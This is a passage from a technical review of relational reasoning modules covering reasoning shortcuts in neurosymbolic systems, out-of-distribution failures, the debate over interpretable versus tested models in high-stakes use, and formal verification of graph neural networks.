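The answers clearly depend on the triplets, which is almost inevitable once the picture is removed. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, where the picture stays available, Qwen still scored 26.1% after its reasoning was replaced with irrelevant text. The stricter method lowered scores on GQA by 6 to 27 points, but it raised Gemma's score from 38.3% to 44.6% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Triplets also beat lists of isolated concepts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

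The test doesn't show how the model arrived at the triplets. The model has both the picture and the question when it writes them, so it could choose "pancake" first and then write a triplet that contains the word. The self-explaining graph networks that passed on their answers through an irrelevant node could also choose an answer before giving an explanation. This is less worrying here because nothing in the method rewards the model for giving words a private meaning, and anyone can check a triplet against the picture. Another language model did this and rated the accuracy of Qwen's triplets at 3.5 out of 5 on GQA.

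### One neuron for each name

*Neural Structural Reasoner* (Jia, Pan and Ji, 2026) describes a network whose neurons are named from the start. It has one neuron for each entity in a knowledge graph, one for each relation and its inverse, and one for each combination of an entity and a relation. A fact such as "Ana is a parent of Ben" becomes a connection of strength 1 between the neurons for (Ana, parent of) and (Ben, child of).

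To answer "Ana is a parent of whom?", the network switches on the neurons for "Ana" and "parent of". Only their combination receives both signals and passes the threshold, and its connection leads to Ben. For facts missing from the graph, the network learns which relations or chains of relations tend to link the same entities, and follows those instead. Each candidate answer t gets

score(t) = max s(p) or Σ s(p)

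over all the paths p that reach it, where s(p) is the learned strength of the association. Tests on held-out data decide between the maximum and the sum.

Every step of a path has a name, so a person can judge it. In one example, the network predicts an embassy link between Brazil and the UK because a relation based on United Nations votes connects them, and that relation often accompanies embassies. Anyone reading the trace can easily see that the prediction relies on a correlation, not on the reason countries open embassies.

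The usual measure of accuracy averages 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right answer in the network's list.

| Dataset | Neural Structural Reasoner | Best of the ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Nations | 0.814 | 0.856 |
| Kinship | 0.652 | 0.793 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.589 | 0.637 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.365 | 0.511 |

It trained in 0.6 hours on FB15k-237, compared with 10.4 hours for the most accurate competing method. But it can't yet work from pictures, because someone has to supply the entities and relations as symbols. A learned detector could supply them, but the names would then be only as trustworthy as the detector.

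### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which detects named concepts, with logical rules that derive an answer from those concepts. Training usually checks only the answer, so the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the answers are right but the concepts don't match their names.

Suppose a network outputs whether each pair of objects has the "same shape" and the "same colour", and the rule is to answer "yes" if either is true. Swapping the two outputs would not change the answer.

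| Pair | Correct reports (shape, colour) | Swapped reports | Answer, either way | "Same shape but not colour", correct | The same question, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, red cube | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Red cube, blue cube | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red cube, red sphere | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red cube, blue sphere | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No | No | No |

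Training on the original rule can never reveal the swap, because these four cases are the only possible ones. The error appears when someone reuses the reports with a new rule, as in the last two columns. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give a more alarming example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still always stop correctly. If an ambulance reuses the detector with a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

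Unlike the mixing described earlier, this swap doesn't need a readout network to undo it. The rule is fixed and correct, but the swapped concepts still satisfy it because it treats both alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can also satisfy a rule trivially. For example, a network that never outputs "left of" satisfies "If a is left of b, then b is right of a" in every scene.

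Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* to networks that also learn the rule. These networks are closer to relational modules, whose readout network is always learned. Learning the rule makes the problem much worse. When the task was to decide whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

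Trained networks do fall into these shortcuts. On a version of CLEVR with two to four objects per picture, three systems each scored 0.99 for their answers, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.19 to 0.25 for their concepts. The system that scored 0.25 had the correct rule from the start.

### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts during training. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd, leaving out every training pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can fit the remaining pairs by coding even digits as 0 and odd ones as 1, subtracting the second code from the first, and answering "odd" when the difference is 1. It then gets the missing pairs wrong, because their difference is −1.

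| Labels during training | Score on familiar kinds of pair | Score on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Also examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Also the digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling the digits fixes the concepts but not the rule, so the network still fails on most of the missing pairs. Even with both kinds of label, and when Bortolotti and colleagues gave it the true digits, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on those pairs. Labels are also expensive, and ruling out every shortcut may require labelled examples of every combination of concepts.

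Another remedy is to train on several tasks that share the same concepts. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Training it on the products as well rules this out, since 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. But the network could still swap 4 and 5, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they write in their 2025 survey that only the correct reading remains. Asking which digit is larger would rule out the swap. So would adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which determine all four digits without a second task.

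If shortcuts remain, a network can still show which of its concepts are uncertain. The bears method trains several detectors, typically five to ten, and encourages them to find different shortcuts. In the example with shapes and colours, one detector might be correct and another swapped. For the red and blue cubes, both still produce the answer "yes", but their average is 50% for "same shape" and 50% for "same colour", which is a useful warning that these concepts are uncertain.

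A single detector usually can't represent this uncertainty, because most systems treat the concepts as independent. If two concepts each have a 50% chance of being true, independence implies a 25% chance that neither is, so the system would answer "no" a quarter of the time. Training penalises those answers, which pushes the detector towards false confidence. On the odd-sum task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that bears raised the concept score from 0.07 to 0.30 in a system that learned its own rule, so most concepts were still wrong.

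### What it takes to fix a meaning

Inner products and differences determine the form of a relation, such as whether swapping the objects changes its sign. This makes the relation easier to investigate but doesn't determine what it compares. Names determine that only if something connects them to the world. People make this connection in the Neural Structural Reasoner, and a reader can check it one triplet at a time in a Relational Bottleneck Model.

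A task can also fix what a network's concepts mean without concept labels, if only one interpretation gives the right answers. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if a task has no shortcuts that give each input a single definite reading, a perfectly trained network must learn the intended concepts and rule, up to renaming. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts and that spreading probability over several readings never helps. Their experiments were consistent with this. When the task was to add two digits, which has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately, a system that learned its own rule scored 0.98 for its answers and 0.99 for its concepts.

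*Constraint-Based Analysis* tests for this before training by treating the rules as a constraint problem and checking whether it has exactly one solution. Checking only that no two concepts can swap can miss longer cycles, in which each concept takes the next one's place.

None of this applies directly to the 2017 Relation Network, because the guarantee covers a short list of concepts with definite values, and a relation vector has 256 continuous numbers with no assigned roles. CLEVR has separate questions about size, colour, material and shape, which should exclude many swaps, but the guarantee would still require putting a list of concepts between the pair function and the readout network, much as the physicists had to narrow their relation vectors to find forces.

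## How the modules fail on problems unlike their training

The evidence is mixed on whether a module's lack of semantics predicts failure on out-of-distribution problems, which differ systematically from the training data. A link would make sense, because a module that compares sizes by a fixed rule should keep working on unfamiliar shapes, while one that has only memorised its training data should not. The evidence covers four kinds of change: more objects, new combinations of familiar properties, values outside the trained range, and irrelevant objects. A module can cope with one of these and fail on another.

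### More objects

Stabinger and colleagues point out that larger scenes give the module many more relation vectors to combine. If we count each pair once, 6 objects make 15 pairs and 12 objects make 66. If half the objects in each scene are cubes and half are spheres, a pair function g that returns 1 for two objects of the same shape and 0 otherwise would return 1 for 6 pairs in the smaller scene and 30 in the larger one.

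| Pooling | 6 objects | 12 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 30 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

A readout network f trained only on scenes of 6 objects never received a sum above 15. Its output for a sum of 30 depends on how its learned function extends beyond 15, which no training example determined.

The mean and the maximum stay within the range seen in training, but the answers can still be wrong. To count matching pairs from the mean, f would learn to multiply by 15, so if 30 pairs matched among 12 objects, it would answer 7. The maximum can't be used to count pairs, but it still shows whether any pair matches.

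In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how ordinary networks whose units replace negative values with zero behave beyond their training data. The output of such a network eventually follows a straight line, as in the earlier case of parity. They proved that this happens quickly in very wide two-layer networks under idealised training, where the slope along any direction away from zero approaches a constant and the difference shrinks like 1/t at distance t from zero. In their experiments with more realistic networks, the output became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

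For example, suppose g returns 1 for every pair, and f must work out how many objects there are. The sum is 10 for five objects and 15 for six, so near the edge of its training data f adds one object for every five pairs. If f continued in a straight line, it would estimate 6 + 51/5 = 16.2 objects for a sum of 66, when the correct answer is 12. The module fails because the correct readout is a curve, even though every relation vector has a clear meaning. It could succeed at counting pairs instead of objects, since that readout is a straight line.

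Even when the function is linear, the proof that these networks learn it correctly requires training data in every direction from zero. Errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive in training or one never changed. The proof doesn't cover the 2017 module because its pooled vector never has negative values, although larger scenes don't produce negative values either.

The right pooling can take over the curved part of a problem. To find shortest routes, a standard algorithm repeatedly updates each place u using its neighbours v:

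distance(u) = minᵥ [distance(v) + length(v, u)]

If the network pools by taking the minimum, its learned parts only have to add two numbers. If it pools by summing, they have to imitate the minimum, which is not a linear function. As Xu and colleagues expected, networks with minimum pooling did much better on larger graphs and unfamiliar lengths. Maximum pooling also beat summing at finding the largest number of links at any node. The choice mattered less on graphs like those in training, so an ordinary test could easily fail to reveal the difference. Even maximum pooling did worse after training on graphs where every node had the same number of links.

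### New combinations

In 2017, the Relation Network succeeded on Sort-of-CLEVR, which has only 12 possible objects (two shapes in six colours). Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, suspected that the module might have memorised them. They built 12 datasets of pictures that each showed two objects, and the network had to decide whether the two had the same colour and shape. Each dataset left out one combination of colour and shape. In one, the network trained on cyan circles and green squares but never on a cyan square.

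Average accuracy rose to about 90% on the training data and stayed at chance on pictures with the combination left out of training. This is good evidence that these networks had not learned a general relation of sameness. But they had only 11 kinds of object to learn from, which makes memorising easy.

Kim and colleagues also tested how easily a network learns sameness. Each picture showed two small patterns of random black and white squares, placed anywhere on a blank background. They trained Relation Networks from scratch on 20 million pictures at each of several picture sizes. Larger pictures allow more arrangements, and the networks learned the task less often as the pictures grew. At 180 by 180 pixels, none of the ten runs succeeded. A control network that received each pattern in a separate image learned the task at every size. This suggests that the difficulty lay in separating the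 objects, which the grid does not do.

Kim and colleagues went too far in concluding that networks without feedback are fundamentally unable to learn visual relations efficiently and robustly. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) changed only the training method for plain image networks of the kind that had struggled in 2018. They used ten versions of the same-different task, each with a different type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. After ordinary training, the networks mostly performed at about chance, even on the types of shape they had been trained on.

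The alternative was meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that should need only a small adjustment, based on 4 to 10 labelled pictures of one type, to give right answers on further pictures of that type. With the same training pictures as before, the six-layer network became almost perfect on familiar types. When Gupta and colleagues left one type out of training, it scored about 95% or better on all but three of the types. This test is easier in one respect, because the network sees a few labelled examples of the new type before it answers. But the result shows that the earlier failure came at least partly from the training method.

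Larger models can transfer a comparison further. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) trained two vision-language models, Qwen3VL-2B and Gemma3-4B, to match squiggles. Both were then nearly perfect on new squiggles that were no more complex, and their accuracy declined gradually on more complex ones. They could also match mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, and they improved at matching faces. The models could not have learned labels for these particular shapes, so they must have compared visual details directly.

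Results vary between designs even on tasks without relations. In the single-object part of *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), a fine-tuned ViLT model fell from 94.7% on familiar data to 77.2% out of distribution, while a fine-tuned image generator used as a classifier rose from 97.2% to 99.5%.

### Values outside the trained range

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of change with the same design. Its puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which a person completes a three-by-three grid of pictures by choosing the missing one from eight candidates. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, such as "the shapes get darker along each row". A rule combines a relation (here, progression), a type of object (shapes) and an attribute (colour, which is a shade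 of grey).

The Wild Relation Network is a version of the Relation Network in which each object is a whole panel. For each candidate answer, it adds up the relation vectors for all pairs among the eight given panels and that candidate, then turns the sum into a score. It chooses the candidate with the highest score. On an ordinary test, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the best standard image network. A network that received only the eight candidates was right 22.4% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

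In a second version, the network also had to predict the rule by outputting yes or no for each of 12 labels, such as "shape", "colour" and "progression".

| What was new in the test | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles | Familiar puzzles, stating the rule | New puzzles, stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Colours and sizes between the trained ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 92.3% | 67.4% |
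| Pairings of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 73.4% | 51.7% |
| Pairings of rules | 63.9% | 41.9% | 74.5% | 56.3% |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4% | 19.0% | 80.0% | 20.1% |
| All rules about types of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 78.1% | 16.4% |
| All rules about colours of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 85.2% | 13.0% |
| Colours and sizes above the trained range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 93.6% | 15.5% |

(The tests differ in difficulty, so the fair comparisons are within a row.)

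Training the network to state the rule helped a lot when the new puzzles paired familiar rules or attributes in new ways, but barely helped with unfamiliar rules. When the new puzzles used values above the trained range, it raised accuracy on familiar puzzles by 24 points but slightly lowered accuracy on the new ones. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive the new values. If so, its comparison could have been sound but received bad inputs.

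The network's labels for a problem's rule helped show when to trust its answer. It chose the right panel 87.4% of the time when the labels were correct and 34.8% when they weren't. Someone using the network would not know whether the labels were correct, but the network's confidence in them also predicted accuracy. The labels are an incomplete explanation, though, because they don't specify which pattern applies to which attribute. "Shape sizes progress and line colours follow exclusive-or" gets the same labels as "line colours progress and shape sizes follow exclusive-or".

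Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, surpassed the 62.6%, reaching 98.0% by adding more relational layers and a new way of encoding magnitudes. They made this comparison on the ordinary test, so their result doesn't show how the new design would do on the harder rows of the table.

Extrapolation theory suggests a remedy when people know the right formula. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the motion of bodies under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. The networks did badly on unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then supplied another input for each pair,

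mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ) / |xᵥ − xᵤ|³

where m is mass and x is position. Apart from a constant, this is the acceleration that body v causes in body u. It adds no information, because the network already had the masses and positions, but the learned functions now only have to add and scale. The networks then extrapolated much better.

### Puzzles with a shortcut

A high score on matrix puzzles can also come from a flaw in the answer choices. In RAVEN, a popular 2019 set of these puzzles, each wrong answer differs from the right one in one attribute. Suppose the choices include a large black triangle, a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black circle. Most are large, most are black and most are triangles, so the large black triangle must be the answer. A network can learn to pick the answer with the most common attributes without using the grid.

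I-RAVEN, a corrected version of RAVEN, balances the answer choices. In one example from *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), three attributes have two possible values each, and the eight candidates cover all eight combinations. Each value appears four times, so a model can't find the answer by choosing the most common values. The Wild Relation Network could not have used that shortcut even in RAVEN, because it scores each candidate without receiving the others.

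Researchers still use the original RAVEN puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) shows a model 140 of them, each as a single image containing the grid and all eight choices. A model that hasn't trained on RAVEN has less opportunity to learn the shortcut in the answer choices, but balancing the choices would rule it out.

I-RAVEN-X presents its puzzles as lists of numbers. It lengthens the rows from 3 panels to 10 and widens the range of values from 10 to 1,000. Some rules involve arithmetic. For example, the last value in a row may be the sum of the others. The models below are a language model from 2023 and two early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps.

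| Model | All puzzles, original | All puzzles, extended | Arithmetic, original | Arithmetic, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 74.0% | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 had almost stopped getting the arithmetic right, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. An average over many relations can hide the loss of one. The reasoning models did much better, and they are well behind the models of late 2026, so these scores don't show the limits of current models. In the matching task described earlier, GPT-5.4 already chose the right relation every time.

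Progress with pictures has been less even. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), the video generator Sora-2 did very well on progressions of shape and number but had trouble with rotations and combined rules.

### Irrelevant objects

Adding irrelevant objects can cause errors even when g is nearly perfect. Suppose g returns 0.02 instead of exactly 0 for a pair that doesn't match. With 6 objects and no matches, the sum is 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, which f can safely round to zero. With 12 objects, the sum is 66 × 0.02 = 1.32, which rounds to one match. Inspecting individual relation vectors wouldn't reveal this error, because matches and non-matches would still be cleanly separated. Taking the maximum instead of the sum avoids the error, since the maximum stays at 0.02. Taking the mean lets extra objects dilute a real match. With one matching pair, the mean falls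 from 0.085 for 6 objects to 0.035 for 12.

Traffic is a practical test because most road users near a car don't affect how it should drive. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each recorded driving scene and mark every road user that might influence the driver. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, only 13% counted as relevant. The researchers then deleted all the other road users and had three forecasting models, two of which use attention layers, predict the car's path again.

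Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. For MultiPath++, deleting the irrelevant road users raised the average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the error fell in 43% of scenes and partly offset the increases in others. The typical change in a single scene, in either direction, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models and versions tested, the typical change was between 25% and 38%. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some of those by as much as eight.

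The models did distinguish relevant road users from irrelevant ones. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for an equal number of irrelevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why deleting irrelevant ones had an effect. The models may have overfitted to details such as cars in a distant car park, and scenes with few road users may have been rare in training. In some scenes, the predicted path broke the rules of the road after the deletion, so the models may have used other vehicles to locate the road, although they also had a map. A relation vector for a parked car might then encode where the road is, which someone looking for interactions between drivers would probably miss.

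Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced the relative change in one model from 25.1% to 22.3% and made it more accurate. More training data also helped. The most accurate design was not always the least sensitive, so sensitivity has to be tested separately from accuracy. These models date from 2022, and their numbers may not hold for the forecasting systems of 2026.

Camposampiero and colleagues ran a related test on the two reasoning models. Adding ten random, irrelevant attributes to every panel lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 81.0% to 69.8% and R1's from 82.8% to 77.0%. Replacing exact values with probabilities lowered o3-mini's accuracy to 75.6% and R1's to 63.0%. With both changes together, accuracy fell much further than either change alone would suggest, to 17.0% for o3-mini and about 23% for R1, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

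### Does a readable module fail less?

Some modules generalise even though nobody can interpret them. The learned poolings that found the second-smallest number kept most of their accuracy on much longer collections, and meta-learning worked without making any part of the image network easier to interpret. Interpretable modules can also fail. DINOv2, the vision transformer with working "same" and "different" directions, did no better than chance on realistic pictures, and the network with explicit rules failed on values above its training range.

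Some quantities do help on problems unlike the training data. The short formula for dark matter lost much less accuracy in dense regions than the network it came from, and supplying the gravitational acceleration helped networks handle unfamiliar masses. In both cases, the quantity had a formula that remained accurate for the new values. A direction that separates "same" from "different" in one set of pictures has no such formula, so the evidence for its meaning covers only inputs like those it was tested on.

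These comparisons can't show how often readable modules fail, because the tasks, designs and training data all differ. A fairer test would compare networks on the same task to find which internal property predicts their errors. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) comes close. It compares four networks, including the Wild Relation Network, on simplified matrix puzzles with 40 rules, some of them absent from training. For each unfamiliar rule, the study examines the cloud of activations that examples of the rule produce. The geometry of these clouds accurately predicted the networks' errors. Measuring it doesn't require knowing what any single activation represents, but it does require examples of the new rule, so it can't be used to predict errors from a change that nobody has anticipated.

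## Whether testing can justify high-stakes use without an explanation

Readability is not a sure guide to whether a module will work on new problems, so it isn't obvious that a hospital or power company should demand an explanation before relying on a module. The debate has mostly concerned medicine and criminal justice, but its arguments also apply to relational modules.

### The case for readable models

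Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. A readable model, in this sense, has a restricted form that suits its field, such as a short list of rules. The argument has five main premises:

- **Readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.** COMPAS, a proprietary score used in the US justice system, predicts whether someone will be arrested again from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates.
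- **A separate explanation can't be completely faithful.** If it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and the user doesn't know which.
- **Even a correct explanation can leave out what matters.** For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.
- **People often know things the model doesn't.** COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to adjust for it without knowing how the score works.
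- **Complicated models invite human error.** If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

The first premise matters most, because if readable models were much less accurate, their other advantages would have to make up for the extra errors. Rudin's evidence mostly concerns tables whose columns already have clear meanings, and the argument applies strongly to the Relation Network when its input is a table. The version given CLEVR's table of shapes scored 96.4%. A system that correctly translated 96.4% of the questions into their underlying programs would do at least as well, and anyone could read its reasoning.

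The evidence from pictures and molecules is mixed. The inner-product design outperformed competing designs at the card game Set, but answering through written relations made vision-language models less accurate on photographs. The short formula for how molecules bind to metal was also much less accurate than its network.

Rudin proposes a law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For relational modules, even the weaker law would let buyers see how much accuracy, if any, they gain from the opaque version.

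### The case for testing

Those who disagree argue that testing can be enough, as it often is in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. When people know this little about causes, evidence that a treatment or computer system works is a better reason to trust it than a plausible account of how it works. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can also leave some patients undiagnosed.

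Reading a model can mislead people as well. In one dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Someone who read "asthma lowers the risk" in a model might conclude that these patients need less care. But the same case supports Rudin's position, since a doctor can only correct such a rule after seeing it.

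On this view, developers would need much more than a good test score. They would have to state exactly what the system is for, as drug makers do, and test it on data from varied settings. Then they would have to compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it once it is in use. The Relation Network's score on CLEVR would be weak evidence here because one generator made all the pictures.

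Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion by examining explanation methods. They argue that these methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decision concerns a single patient. They recommend rigorous validation instead, on the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use.

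Explanations can still help people check a system as a whole. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends them for finding flaws and biases. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine. Heatmaps that are unreliable for individual patients could still reveal a fault like this if it recurs across many of them.

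Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. A review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quotes an analogy with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still explains it. The analogy is only partly convincing, because physicists know when the gas law fails, whereas nobody has established similar limits for heatmaps of a Relation Network.

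The critics also have newer evidence. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes current explanation methods as unstable, only partly faithful and poorly validated in clinics. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make it harder for users to notice wrong predictions. So researchers also need to test whether an explanation helps, by comparing doctors who receive it with doctors who don't.

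### What people would need to know about a module

Suppose a module compares pairs of spots on a scan and reports whether a cancer has spread. The people involved would have different questions about it.

| Who asks | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | How often is it right for patients like this one? | Tests on similar patients |
| Doctor | One spot is an old scar. What is the answer without it? | Running the module again without that spot |
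| Doctor | Radiotherapy has changed how these spots look. Does that matter? | Knowing which features the pair function compares, or tests on such patients |
| Engineer | What happens with 40 spots instead of 10? | Tests at that size, or a proof about g and f |
| Patient | Which findings changed the result? | Running the module on altered scans |

Rudin's fourth premise has less force when the extra knowledge only removes an object, as with the scar. Removing one of ten spots leaves the complete set of pairs for nine, so the readout network f receives a normal sum if its training included scans with nine spots. This works only if each spot is a separate object. If the objects are cells in an image grid, someone would have to paint over the scar, which might confuse the image network. The radiotherapy question is harder because the doctor needs to know whether the pair function g compares something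 that the treatment altered.

*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* argues that giving the patient an account of the whole decision process is neither feasible nor necessary. It suggests that an explanation should cover the main factors, the factors that decided the result, or the reasons for divergent results. People can investigate all three by changing the input and running the module again, without knowing what any relation vector stands for. But this may not tell the patient whether the module's comparison was medically sensible.

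### What tests can prove

Suppose a module makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, as long as future cases come from the same population.

The evidence is much weaker for small groups. If 1% of the patients have a metal implant, the test included only about 30 people with one. A module that was wrong for 9.5% of these patients would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 30 right. Developers can collect more scans of people with implants, but only if they realise that implants might matter.

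Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in some set. The earlier proofs about monotonic networks are one example. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proved that no algorithm can verify graph networks in every case.

Sälzer and Lange's proof relies on a puzzle about dominoes with letters on the top and bottom. The goal is to lay dominoes in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same word, using as many copies of each given type as you like. With the types a/ab and ba/a, placing one of each in that order spells "aba" on both rows. No algorithm can tell, for every set of types, whether a solution exists. Sälzer and Lange showed how to turn any such puzzle into a graph network that outputs 0 for some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm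 that could always determine whether a network ever outputs 0 could therefore also tell whether any puzzle has a solution, so no such algorithm exists.

This result applies to networks that give one answer for a whole graph, when the graph can be any size and its labels can carry enough information. It doesn't prevent proofs about particular networks. Sälzer and Lange also showed that an algorithm can always verify answers about a single node if every node has a limited number of links. With three layers and at most four links per node, only nodes within three steps can affect the answer, so at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 nodes matter. These nodes can be linked in only finitely many ways, and for each one the algorithm can check the network as an ordinary neural network.

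A Relation Network compares every object with every other, so the number of comparisons per object is limited only if the number of objects in the scene is. The impossibility proof doesn't directly cover Relation Networks, because their input contains no links. For a fixed number of objects, the module is one large ordinary network, so it can be verified in principle. But the 2017 version applies a pair function with 1,024 units to 4,096 pairs, which makes about 4.2 million units in the pair function alone.

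Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes more cases decidable, though still hard. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows that the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which every node also receives a total over all nodes. They point out that links between every pair of nodes would have the same effect, which makes these networks closer to a Relation Network.

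For such networks, verification is NEXPTIME-complete or coNEXPTIME-complete, depending on the question. This proves that no method can be fast in every case. Limiting the number of nodes makes the problem easier, but it is still NP-complete or coNP-complete. The team's simple prototype became much slower when the graph grew from one node to two.

### Checking small changes to one graph

Verification is more practical when it covers only small changes to a particular graph. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNev, a program that searches for an allowed change that would alter the network's answer. Allowed changes can include adding or deleting a few links and changing a node's properties within set ranges. If the program proves that no such change exists, the answer is safe from those changes.

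GNNev first checks only the last layer, allowing its inputs to take any value within calculated limits. If none of these values changes the answer, the proof is finished. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and tries again. It works for sum, maximum and mean pooling. In tests with sum pooling on two networks of scientific papers, it checked the effect of deleting up to two links within 40 seconds per paper on one network and 120 seconds on the other.

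On a dataset for detecting fraud on Amazon, Liu and colleagues allowed only the length of the username to change, between 1 and 10. This was enough to change how a network with mean pooling classified 29.1% of the nodes. To recognise this as a fault, the researchers only needed to know that something so easy to manipulate shouldn't determine whether someone is flagged for fraud, not what any relation vector meant.

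### Electrical grids, verified but not explained

In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied formal verification to graph networks that predict the voltage at each junction of an electrical grid. Engineers want such networks because they are faster than conventional calculations. The study used standard test grids rather than a grid in operation.

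The researchers first measured accuracy in the usual way. On a grid with 39 junctions, a network that used the properties of the power lines had about a twentieth of the squared error of the best network without them. They then tried to prove that the predicted voltages would stay within the grid's safe limits if the inputs changed slightly. Their method calculates a region that contains every possible output and checks whether the region lies within the limits. The region can also include outputs the network would never produce, so some checks are inconclusive.

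| Grid | Proved safe, power varies by 0.001% | Power varies by 1% | Power and line properties vary by 1% | Time per case, last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 junctions | 99.3% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 5.8 s |
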